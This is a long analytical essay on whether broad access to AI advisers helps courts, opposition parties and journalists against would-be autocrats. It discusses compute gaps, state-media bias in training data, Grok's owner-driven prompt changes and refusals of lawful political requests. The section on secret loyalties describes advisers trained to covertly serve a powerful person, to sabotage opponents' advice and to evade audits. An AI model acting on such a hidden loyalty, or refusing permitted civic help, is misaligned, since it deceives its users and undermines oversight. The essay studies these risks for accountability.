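Noy and Zhang (2023) found something similar in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 professionals writing tasks such as press releases and short reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, the quality of their work was 18% higher, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. Results for programmers are similar. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. A coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, and less experienced developers gained more.

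Business advice is closer to political advice, and the pattern was different in a trial of it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes how some small-business owners in Kenya were given an AI mentor, built on GPT-4, to consult by WhatsApp, while others got a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the mentor, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

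These results may differ because some AI answers take more judgment to use than others. A support agent can send the suggested reply and see right away whether it solves the customer's problem. A shopkeeper who gets AI advice to cut prices, advertise or find a new supplier has to work out which suggestion suits her shop, and may not learn for months whether she chose well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) found both effects in one group of 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had scored below average improved by 43% and the others by 17%. On a business problem chosen because the AI would tend to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

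Debating also requires judgment. *When GenAI Increases Inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports an experiment at a university debating competition, where AI helped the stronger debaters more. Ming's pilot was small, but its results are consistent with this finding. A few people reasoned well with an AI, while most copied it or used it to confirm a guess.

The answer may differ between steps of a check. The government's drafters already know that the clause on page 60 would let the governing party capture the election commission, so an AI that reads the bill and explains the clause helps almost nobody except the other side. That favors the defenders more than any result in the table. Deciding whether to sue, bargain or call a protest is more like running a shop in Kenya, because an experienced party leader might get much more out of the same adviser than a new civic group. A group that picked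 the wrong suggestion could end up worse off than if it had never asked.

None of these studies measured a contest between rivals. If every shop on a street gets better at advertising, the customers may stay where they are. An unskilled worker also differs from a poorly funded organisation. Opposition parties and human rights groups often have excellent lawyers but very little money, so they could resemble the successful Kenyan owners more than the struggling ones. Most of the trials also used AI from 2023 or earlier. A more capable adviser may need less judgment from its user, but its suggestions might also be harder to assess.

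### More computing power behind the same model

Two people with the same model can get advice of different quality if one spends more on inference compute. Davidson and colleagues give the example of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, whose score on a hard mathematics test rose from about 20% to about 80% as it used more computing power to answer.

Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power raises a side's effective strength by 10%. A president who uses a thousand times as much computing power as the opposition then becomes a third stronger, and his chance of winning the contest above rises from 67% to 73%. If each tenfold increase adds 50% instead, his strength more than triples and his chance rises to 87%. Even though both sides use the same model, the opposition is then about as badly off as if it had no AI and the president's AI tripled his strength.

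Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth for political strategy. The return is probably lower than in mathematics, where a problem has one right answer and a computer can try many approaches and discard the failures. A strategist who generates ten thousand plans for dealing with a hostile judge still has to guess which would work. The return could be higher for tasks that divide easily, such as reading every message a dissident has sent or, for a journalist, every contract a ministry has signed.

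Extra spending on computing power also helps less as a problem becomes easier for the model. An opposition party needs only enough to find the flaw in a bill. Once the party has found it, the government gains nothing by checking the same clause a thousand more times.

### Private data

The government also has data that nobody else can legally see, including tax records, intelligence reports and officials' personnel files. How much this matters depends on the question. The bill, the existing law and the list of commissioners are enough to work out what the clause on page 60 does. But working out which generals would obey an order to close parliament requires information about those generals, and a president with a loyal intelligence service has more of it.

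Defenders have private information too. A party's local volunteers know which voters are wavering, civil servants leak documents to reporters, and a legislator may hear about a plan from a colleague who trusts her. An AI adviser could make this information much more useful, for example by comparing a leaked memo with ten years of public contracts. But defenders who put a source's documents into someone else's system run a greater risk of exposing them than a ministry that uses its own computers.

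The autocrat's information problem also limits the incumbent's advantage here, increasingly so as he removes checks and his officials grow more afraid of him.

### The power to act on advice

Good advice is of little use to people who can't act on it. In the interview, Davidson imagines a president automating a government body that has formal legal authority. Opponents could have an equally good AI analyse the situation and recommend a response, but their AI would have no authority to act inside that body, and they couldn't replace the president's AI with it. The same conclusion appears in AXRP's discussion of robot soldiers, since outsiders can't install their own software on an army's machines.

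In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) defends letting people use an AI through an interface the developer controls, without giving them a copy they could modify. Critics say this centralises power in developers' hands. Shevlane accepts that governments or independent bodies may need to oversee developers' decisions about access, but he doubts that giving everyone unrestricted access would spread power more evenly.

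Shevlane expects many AI technologies to add most to the power of people who already have legal authority, money or the means to collect data. He compares this to handcuffs. When good handcuffs become widely available, the police benefit because they have the legal right to arrest people, but other buyers don't gain that right. Similarly, an employee can't arrive at work and ask to use AI surveillance on her boss. Still, Shevlane says there is no simple relationship between wide availability and equality.

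His examples fit surveillance better than advice. Handcuffs are useless to someone who can't make arrests, but an opposition lawyer who learns that a decree breaks the constitution needs only the right to sue. Still, advice does tend to be worth more to people with more choices. Suppose each side can make one move, that any given move has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, and that a perfect adviser knows which ones would work. Without the adviser, both sides succeed 20% of the time. With it, a president who has ten possible moves succeeds whenever at least one of the ten would work, which is

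1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of the time. An opposition leader with three possible moves succeeds only 49% of the time, and someone with a single move stays at 20%. The adviser is equally good for everyone, yet it widens the gap.

This version of Shevlane's doubt, applied to advisers, is probably the best reason to expect incumbents to gain more from broad access than the customer-support study would suggest. A president can change the date of an announcement, appoint a rival to an embassy, or prosecute one opponent and pardon another, while a judge mostly has to wait for a case.

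The argument is weaker when defenders pool their choices. One court has few moves, but the courts, newspapers, parties, unions and provincial governments of a large country may together have more than the president does. They would have to agree on which to use, though, while a president can choose alone. During backsliding, each check that a leader removes also leaves the defenders with fewer moves, which makes their advisers less useful.

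### The gap in 2026

No government or company is yet known to have anything like the superhuman strategist in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios. But AI developers have better models than the public has, because they use new ones internally before releasing them, often for months. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and hadn't released it when Davidson and colleagues published their report in April 2025.

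In spring 2026 Anthropic went further and decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Its own staff and a small number of customers could use the model. Anthropic also gave access to companies that run important software and networks, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

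Only the model's hacking ability was the danger, but Anthropic held back the whole model, so a reporter couldn't use whatever skill it had at explaining a decree or forecasting a court ruling. The companies in Project Glasswing didn't get a general strategist either, because their access was for defensive work. Restricting a model for one ability, even with good reason, can also widen the gap in advice. The restriction also left one company to decide whose defences mattered most.

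With the controlled interfaces that Shevlane describes, a developer could restrict access more narrowly by setting different rules for different users and uses. It could let only a small group of testers use a model's full hacking abilities, and give the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests but answers other questions. People could still ask the public version what a public administration bill would do to the election commission. But it might refuse to help an investigator test whether the commission's vote-counting software is secure, so even this narrower restriction could make it harder to hold officials to account.

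People who can't use a company's model, or don't trust the company, can turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate is based on test performance, which is an imperfect guide to the quality of advice about a constitutional crisis, and it can't include models that developers have kept secret. A newspaper that downloads a model also has to pay for the hardware to run it, which is expensive for the largest models.

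These gaps are wider for some people than for others. A legislator with an ordinary subscription may be only slightly behind a minister who uses the same public model, but both may be months behind a senior employee of the company that made it. If a government has persuaded companies to cut off an exiled opposition group's accounts, the group may have to rely on an open-weight model and whatever computers it can afford.

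### When a few months matter

A four-month lead seems short compared with democratic backsliding, which often takes years. If the quality of advice in the contest doubles every year, a president four months ahead has advice about 1.26 times as good as the opposition's, and his chance of winning rises from 67% to 72%. Being four months behind is a much smaller problem for the opposition than having no adviser.

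The same delay could matter far more if AI progress accelerated. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and the first version of ChatGPT. If advice doubled in quality with each year's worth of progress, a president four months ahead would have advice eight times as good, and his chance of winning would be 94%. The 40% figure is one researcher's estimate about a situation that has never occurred, and even if he is right, AI might improve much less at political strategy than at programming.

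A short lead can also have lasting effects at today's pace if the leader uses it to remove a check. Suppose a president must win two contests in a row, first packing the supreme court and then postponing an election, and that winning the first doubles his resource advantage from 2:1 to 4:1. If both sides have equal AI throughout, his chance of winning both is 53%. If AI triples only his strength in both contests, his chance rises to 79%. If he has that lead only in the first contest and the opposition fully catches up before the second, his chance is still 69%. The temporary lead gives him about 60% of the benefit of a permanent one because the judges he appointed stay on the court after the opposition gets its adviser.

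For a coup, the timing of a lead in AI matters more than its length. Officers who decide within hours whom to support can't wait for the next model release, so plotters would want to move when their advantage was greatest. Even then, a better model would give the plotters little information about other officers' private loyalties.

Delays in adoption may be longer than delays in release. US congressional aides went 18 months without Copilot, more than four times as long as the lag of open-weight models. A court that takes two years to approve any AI tool will be further behind the president's office than a newspaper that downloads an open-weight model the day it comes out.

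## Whether the public's advisers stay independent of the powerful

The comparison of broad and one-sided access has so far assumed that an adviser works for the person asking. If a president or a company's owner can shape the adviser's answers, people defending checks on power may do worse with the adviser than without one, because they will trust a plan they would otherwise have doubted. Broad access could then be worse than one-sided access, where they at least know they have no expert help.

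### State media in the training data

A ruler can influence what a model learns without the developer's cooperation. Developers train models on text from the web, and governments publish a lot of it for free. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers compared CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with articles that China's government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the matching text.

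Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, extra training on scripted news to see whether this would change its answers. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its Chinese-language answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democratic country. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

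Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested the models indirectly. A model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the unlabelled answers, all translated into one language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For other questions, they chose the answer to the Chinese version about half the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free.

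These comparisons can't prove that state media caused the difference, because people writing freely in Chinese may also be kinder to China than people writing in English. The Llama experiment does show cause and effect, but in a small model, and commercial models learn from far more text. The pattern persists in newer models. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on them and found a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and the pro-government slant of answers in its language.

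Independent publishers may be making the problem worse by blocking AI companies' web crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) separates state-funded outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC, from government-controlled ones. Among English-language pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and the latest jump came mainly from independent outlets leaving the data. State media of both kinds still made up only about 0.2% of all English pages in 2025, compared with almost 18% of all Uyghur pages, so speakers of small languages have more to fear from this than English speakers do.

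Developers can filter a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents an open model, reports filtering Russian-language text by topic because Russian law suppresses one side of some debates. That seems reasonable, but a would-be autocrat could demand that developers use the same technique to filter out his critics' views.

### Instructions from the owner

An owner can change a chatbot's answers more quickly by editing its system prompt, the instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had circulated, without being asked. According to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised to publish Grok's prompts. In July, Grok's new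 prompt included an instruction to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that users accused Grok of tilting to the right again.

The *New York Times* measured the change using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters recreated older versions of Grok by running it with the prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had shifted to the left.

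Musk argues that Grok had been too "woke" and needed correcting, and xAI says it is committed to political neutrality. The test can't settle whether they are right, because it measured which way answers moved, not how accurate they were. It shows that an owner can shift a popular adviser's politics by rewriting a few lines of text, though the leftward movement suggests that he can't do it precisely.

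Grok 4, released that month, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that when someone asked what the model thought, it inferred that it should agree with its maker and searched for its maker's views. The company then told Grok to rely on independent analysis. If this account is right, Grok could defer to Musk without anyone at xAI telling it to.

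### What advisers refuse to do

China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The internet regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" from April to July 2025, then reported that companies, including one called 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

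In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. For example, one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

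The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, and it was much larger than the difference between Chinese and English questions put to the same model. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that Chinese companies just had different data or less capable models. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu call their evidence observational and don't claim that regulation caused the refusals.

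*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. Four Chinese models refused 86% of English requests set in China, but only 24% of the same requests when the place names were changed to foreign ones and nothing else was altered. The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent a user in a Chinese city to official channels.

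The models also refused 60% of requests that involved mobilising people, compared with 33% of those that didn't. They refused more than half of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. China's internet censors also distinguish between criticism and collective action, but the models do so less sharply, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised the government. These refusals are harder for outsiders to track than deleted posts, which they can find and count, because usually only the user sees a refusal.

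American models showed a similar but smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign country. Such a gap therefore doesn't prove that a government ordered it, because general caution about a sensitive subject could also produce it. Whatever the cause, a refusal leaves the person who wants to organise a petition without help.

### The sources an adviser looks up

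Many advisers search for documents before answering, a step called retrieval. This gives a government another way to influence the answers, even if the model's training was sound. Someone who asks about the clause on page 60 may get the ministry's explanation that it prevents vacancies, because no newspaper that is free to read online has covered the clause.

Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories, including Crimea, belonged to. They asked in the languages of the countries that claimed each territory. When a model was asked in one country's language and could retrieve only that country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claim. English-language state media, written for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

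Giving the models state media from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with Wikipedia, the study's standard of fact. So an adviser that draws on every government's account may be less accurate than one that draws on a good encyclopaedia.

### Pressure on the companies

The US government has put pressure on AI companies through its purchasing. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. Defenders can say that taxpayers shouldn't pay for slanted answers and that the order leaves private customers alone. Critics can object that the government decides what counts as neutral, and that a company selling the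 same model to the government and the public may adjust it for both.

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Officials argued that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and went to court. The same threat of lost business would work against a company whose model gave voters an unflattering account of a decree, although nobody in this dispute was trying to change what Claude told ordinary users about politics.

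A government can also cut off access to an adviser. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, about three months after its launch. In a country without a national firewall, a ruler might instead press a provider to close one opposition party's accounts shortly before an election, when its staff relied on the system and had no time to replace it.

### Reading the questions

The ruler may prefer to leave the accounts open and read them. People tell an adviser things they would hide from a pollster, because they need to describe their problem to get useful help. From these private questions, he might therefore learn how many of his supporters are only pretending, which he can't learn from polls. He could also see which judge had asked about resigning and which officers had asked whether an order was legal.

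Chat records exist, though what a government could do with them is conjecture. For several months in 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* required OpenAI to keep many chats that users had deleted. The order wasn't meant for surveillance, but it showed that a conversation may still be stored after a user deletes it.

If people found out that officials were reading their conversations with AI advisers, they would become more careful, and the ruler would lose some of the information. But this would hurt the defenders of checks on power more, because a civil servant who is afraid to describe an unlawful order to her AI adviser can't get advice about it, however good it is.

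### Secret loyalties

All these forms of influence leave traces that a patient outsider might find, but an AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it was deliberately trained to secretly serve someone other than the person or institution it appears to serve. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, since it would appear to put the law and the public good first while working for a small group. They worry most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose AI systems already did the company's research could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, which armies and governments would eventually use.

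A loyal adviser could do damage even without the military robots that stage a coup in their most dramatic scenario. It could give all the help it can to the person it secretly serves and slightly worse advice to his opponents. If the opposition's lawyers asked how to challenge the clause on page 60, it could recommend the weaker of two legal arguments. If a reporter asked which of 40 contracts looked suspicious, it could rank the important one near the bottom.

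Rare sabotage would be hard to tell from ordinary error. Suppose an adviser makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of questions and deliberately misleads on one question in 500. A tester who asked 1,000 typical questions would find about 50 ordinary mistakes and two deliberate ones, with nothing to distinguish the two kinds. Asking many questions about the person she suspected of being behind the sabotage would work better, but only if she suspected the right person.

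Researchers have demonstrated only a small part of the risk that an AI adviser could be secretly loyal to someone powerful. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small research models to have a narrow loyalty to one politician. Tests of the finished models mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data caught it. No commercial adviser is publicly known to have a secret loyalty. No one has shown that a model could act on such a loyalty across many unforeseen situations or pass it on to later models.

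### When judgment affects the choice of adviser

People need good judgment to recognise a good adviser, and they increasingly rely on advisers for that judgment. In *AI for Epistemics: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Forethought argues that an early advantage could therefore grow, because better tools make it easier to see which tools are reliable and worse ones make it harder. Its historical examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which good methods helped people find better ones, and cults that tell members to cut off anyone who questions the group.

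A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose a share *q* of people use an honest adviser and the rest use a slanted one. Each year everyone asks three people at random which to use. Each of the three recommends their own, and the person follows the majority. The ruler then persuades a share *m* of those who chose the honest adviser to switch. The next year's share is

*q*′ = (1 − *m*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

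The second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three people recommend the honest adviser. If the ruler does nothing, a starting share of 60% for the honest adviser grows to 97% in five years, while a starting share of 40% falls to 3%. If he converts 10% of people a year, the honest adviser survives only if more than two thirds of people start with it, and its share then settles at about 83%. If he converts more than one in nine a year, the honest adviser eventually loses all its users, whatever its starting share.

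Real people ask friends which adviser to choose, but they also notice when an adviser is wrong, which helps the honest one. If the ruler did nothing and more than one in nine of those who chose the slanted adviser noticed its failures and switched each year, the honest adviser would win however few people used it at first, as long as some did. People are more likely to notice failures and switch over weather forecasts than over politics, where nobody may ever learn whether the clause was meant to capture the election commission.

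Forethought accepts that such corrections will stop the process at some point, but thinks it fairly likely that people's understanding will end up much better or much worse than in the past. The worse outcome could happen without anyone planning it. For example, an official who sincerely believes his critics are lying may think he is fixing an adviser when he makes it repeat his own view.

Elites might also keep accurate advisers for themselves while everyone else stays misled. Forethought says it can't tell whether this is more or less likely than a decline that affects everyone, but the elite-only scenario looks worse for checks on power. A ruler who believed his own propaganda would probably make the kind of mistakes that brought down many of the dictators in Treisman's study. With an accurate private adviser, he could avoid some of those mistakes while his opponents made more of them.

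### Rival providers and a common government

Competition could limit the harm if one company slants its adviser, because people can switch to another and journalists can compare the two. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that models' judgments of political figures vary with the region where their developers work, partly because developers in different regions choose different data, languages and moderation policies. A reporter who puts the same question to an American and a Chinese model may therefore notice an omission that neither answer would reveal alone.

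But competition protects people only against slants that the providers don't share. Suppose there are five providers, each with an independent 30% chance of slanting its answers about a power grab. The chance that all five do is about 0.2%. If there is also a 20% chance that the government forces all of them to do so at once, the total rises to just over 20%, and even fifty providers wouldn't bring it below 20%. Foreign companies would help only if the government couldn't block them, and their advisers may carry the slant of another government. Models trained on the same web also share some slants without any pressure, which is why models from both OpenAI and Anthropic gave more pro-government answers in Chinese.

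Open-weight models protect better against withdrawal and surveillance. A newspaper that runs one on its own computers can keep using it if the developer stops offering it, and nobody else sees the questions. The model still carries whatever the developer trained into it. According to research that Waight and colleagues cite, it is hard to remove the influence of particular training texts without damaging the model. A newsroom is less equipped to try than an AI company.

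Published rules of behaviour make changes easier to spot. After xAI posted Grok's revised prompt, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) could point to the exact instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. But readers can't learn from a prompt how the model was trained, and a company can break its own published rules. Openness doesn't guarantee independence either, since China publishes the rules that require its companies to censor.

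Independent audits can test an adviser's behaviour directly. A newspaper could copy the method of Liu and colleagues, changing only the country or party named in a request and checking whether the adviser still helps. An audit that counted only English refusals would have missed much of the problem, because the models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers to 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty would also need the training data, which companies rarely show to outsiders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the models, the data and the code used in training.

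Who the auditors work for also matters. China's regulator already audits models' answers to political questions. Pan and Xu cite a report that it does so to make sure companies handle sensitive questions as the government wants. A would-be autocrat who captured an independent AI auditor could use it the same way, much as other leaders have used captured courts.

If a would-be autocrat controlled every AI provider and auditor, older copies of open-weight models would become valuable. A newspaper that had downloaded one before he began pressuring providers would still have an adviser he had not altered. The model would lack information about later laws and appointments, though, so reporters would have to supply those facts from sources he did not yet control.

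## Ways of distributing advisers that would favour accountability

Running an old model on its own computers is a last resort for a newspaper. While courts and elections still work, a country has better ways to distribute advisers, and four questions help to compare them. Do those who hold power to account gain more than incumbents? What misuse does the policy allow? Who can switch the advisers off? Would the policy survive a government that wanted to end it?

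The table gives rough answers for five policies. The answers are judgments, since nobody has tried most of these policies as a check on power.

| Policy | Who gains more | Misuse | Who holds the switch | Under a hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to the whole public | Defenders at spotting and explaining a threat, perhaps incumbents at planning | Plotters get the adviser too | The company, or the ministry that pays | Subscriptions lapse, downloaded models remain |
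| Equal access for trusted outsiders | Defenders, if they also get enough computing power | Leaks, or a plotter among the trusted | Whoever signs the contract | Weak if the executive signs for everyone |
| Earlier access for courts, legislatures, auditors and the press | Defenders, if they are ready to use it | The company can reward its friends | The company | Weak, because one company is easy to pressure |
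| Subsidised computing or a public model | Whoever receives the computing power | Much the same as public release | The funder, until it publishes the model | The subsidy can end, but a published model remains |
| Logging and outside review of executive use | Defenders | Leaked secrets, or spying if it extends to opponents | Whoever keeps the logs | Weak unless outsiders hold copies |

### Different rules for different abilities

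How widely to share an AI system depends partly on what it can do. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic ability with the public wherever possible, and they count forecasting and political and legal analysis as part of it. They expect it to do more good than harm when many people have it, and they fear that one person with sole use of it could gain an overwhelming advantage. Their main worry about sharing it is that AI might become so persuasive that society would be unstable if everyone had it. In that case they would still give it to people from every political party, company employees, auditors and foreign governments.

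Hacking ability would go first to people who secure critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the armed forces, and spread more widely once they had repaired the worst flaws. Several people would watch the repair work so that nobody could secretly save a flaw for later use. Military research ability would stay out of public hands, because terrorists and foreign enemies could use it, but no single person or body would have sole access. Trusted outsiders such as auditors and AI safety institutes would have access alongside representatives of the legislature and the executive, and several government bodies would oversee how the ability was developed and used. The ability to do AI research would go to an AI company's employees and auditors, because if only a few executives had it, they could build secret loyalties into AI systems that nobody else could detect.

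These rules are hard to apply because attack and defence often look alike. Someone repairing a flaw in a voting system must first find it, as an attacker would. A president might ask which judges would give way under pressure so that he can threaten them, and a bar association might ask so that it can support them. Davidson and colleagues accept that some preparations for a coup are hard to distinguish from legal activities such as lobbying, and that misuse may become visible only over many conversations. They suggest keeping records and later reviewing them against each user's official duties, which is possible for a ministry official but not for a member of the public, who has no such duties.

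A single model may have all of these abilities. A company that runs the model on its own computers can let the public use it for legal analysis and only approved defenders use it for hacking, but the company can then cut off anyone's access. If it publishes the model instead, nobody can withdraw it, but users can train away its refusals. The recommendation to share strategic ability as widely as possible is therefore hard to reconcile with the recommendation to hold back cyber ability, at least until defenders have repaired their systems.

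### Advisers for everyone

The simplest policy is to give everybody an adviser. Malta began doing so in May 2026. Under an agreement announced by OpenAI (2026), citizens who finish an online course from the University of Malta get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. They can choose a Microsoft product instead (Thian, *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*).

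More than 29,000 people registered in seven weeks (The Malta Independent, *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme*, 2026). The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, told parliament that by early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished the course (Illum, *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). That is good uptake for something that requires a course, in a country of a little over half a million people. But the figures don't measure how many people ask their new adviser about a bill or a minister, and the experiment in Beijing gives reason to expect that few do.

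Malaysia's scheme is narrower. According to *Budget 2027*, a report from the technology site Lowyat.NET, the country's 2027 budget would add 100,000 free AI subscriptions to the 100,000 that the government began offering this year. People aged 18 to 30 take courses and then get three months' use of selected tools, including Google's Gemini Enterprise and a Malaysian chatbot.

Short subscriptions make it easy for a government to cut off access. If it came to dislike well-informed critics, it could decline to renew the subscriptions without having to ban anything. In Malta, a state body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, manages who gets them. People could still pay for their own or use a free version, so the loss would be modest for most and larger for the poor.

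South Korea's plan is much bigger. Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, reports that it runs until 2030 and requires at least half the models to be domestic. The science ministry is in charge, according to the government's notice *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will offer the service in different ways, so people won't have to visit a state website, according to 24tv.ua's *Южная Корея сделает искусственный интеллект бесплатным для всех 52 миллионов граждан*. Kakao is adding it to the messaging app that nearly the whole country uses, and SK Telecom will let people reach it by phone call or text message, which could bring in older people who otherwise wouldn't use a chatbot.

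Having three providers makes it harder to slant every answer without anyone noticing. But all three depend on the same ministry for money and computer chips, so a hostile government could put pressure on all three at once. The rule about domestic models means a foreign company or government couldn't switch them off, but it also leaves them more exposed to South Korea's own government, which has more power over companies in Seoul than over companies in California.

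The plan also includes AI agents that would work out which benefits a citizen is entitled to and fill in the forms. President Lee Jae Myung has suggested paying people whose use of the service helps improve it, according to the Romanian report *O țară pregătește un AI național gratuit*. Both ideas could attract people with no interest in politics, who might then learn something about it in passing. They could also put a person's tax questions, benefit claims and doubts about the president into the same system. A later government might read these for political purposes, though nothing suggests that the current one intends to.

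Public schemes like these add little misuse as long as they offer models that are already on sale, because a colonel planning a coup can afford a subscription. The gain for ordinary people is also limited, because many already have access to free AI tools, which more than 20 million South Koreans use.

### The same access as the president

Davidson and colleagues propose a stricter standard for any powerful strategic AI that a company doesn't release to the public. Trusted outsiders, who could include the company's board, regulators, legislators from several parties, journalists and academics, should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's own executives. If they can't get access to a particular capability, they should at least be able to monitor how others use it.

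This standard would stop a company from offering a new model to the president's office before offering it to the opposition. It should also cover computing power, since a legislator with the same model as the president but a thousandth of the computing power may get much worse advice.

The nearest real example is OneGov, an American purchasing scheme run by the General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency that buys for the rest of the government. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 through OneGov in August 2025. The terms GSA (2025) announced gave agencies in all three branches up to a year's use and technical help to get started, so Congress and the courts could get the same product as the executive departments they oversee.

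The General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency, signed a deal for Claude that covered all three branches of government. The deal lasted about six months. After President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 against using Anthropic's products, GSA ended the whole deal and removed the company from its AI platform and its main purchasing list, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The order arose from a dispute with the Pentagon that had nothing to do with how Congress or the courts used Claude, but GSA could cancel the deal for them too because it had signed on their behalf. Congress and the courts could avoid this by signing their own contracts and paying from their own budgets.

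OneGov's newer deal with OpenAI is more generous in some ways. The terms GSA announced in September 2026 let state, local and tribal governments join, as well as all three federal branches. They get half off the price of usage, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* adds that they pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user a month. The deal runs to the end of 2028, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

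Including the states matters because a state attorney general or city auditor may belong to a different party from the president. But the discount doesn't narrow the gap in computing power. Suppose a ministry spends $10 million on AI and an audit office spends $100,000. At half price, each can buy twice as much computing power, and the ministry still has a hundred times as much as the audit office. To favour accountability, the discount would have to be larger for the smaller body, or GSA would have to give oversight bodies a fixed amount of computing power for free.

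### A head start for the defenders

A company could go further and give courts, legislatures, auditors and reporters a new model some weeks before ministries get it. Anthropic applied this principle in Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use a model it had withheld from the public to repair their software. No AI developer is publicly known to have given similar early access to the people who check political power.

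Early access would probably help only a little at the current pace of AI progress. In the earlier contest, where the president has twice his opponents' resources and advice doubles in quality every year, a four-month lead for the opponents cuts his chance of winning from 67% to 61%. They would also have to be ready to use the new adviser, and a four-month head start is no use when the US House of Representatives takes 18 months to approve an AI tool for its staff. Early access might help more if AI progress sped up sharply, or if the defenders got it just before a government published a large constitutional bill.

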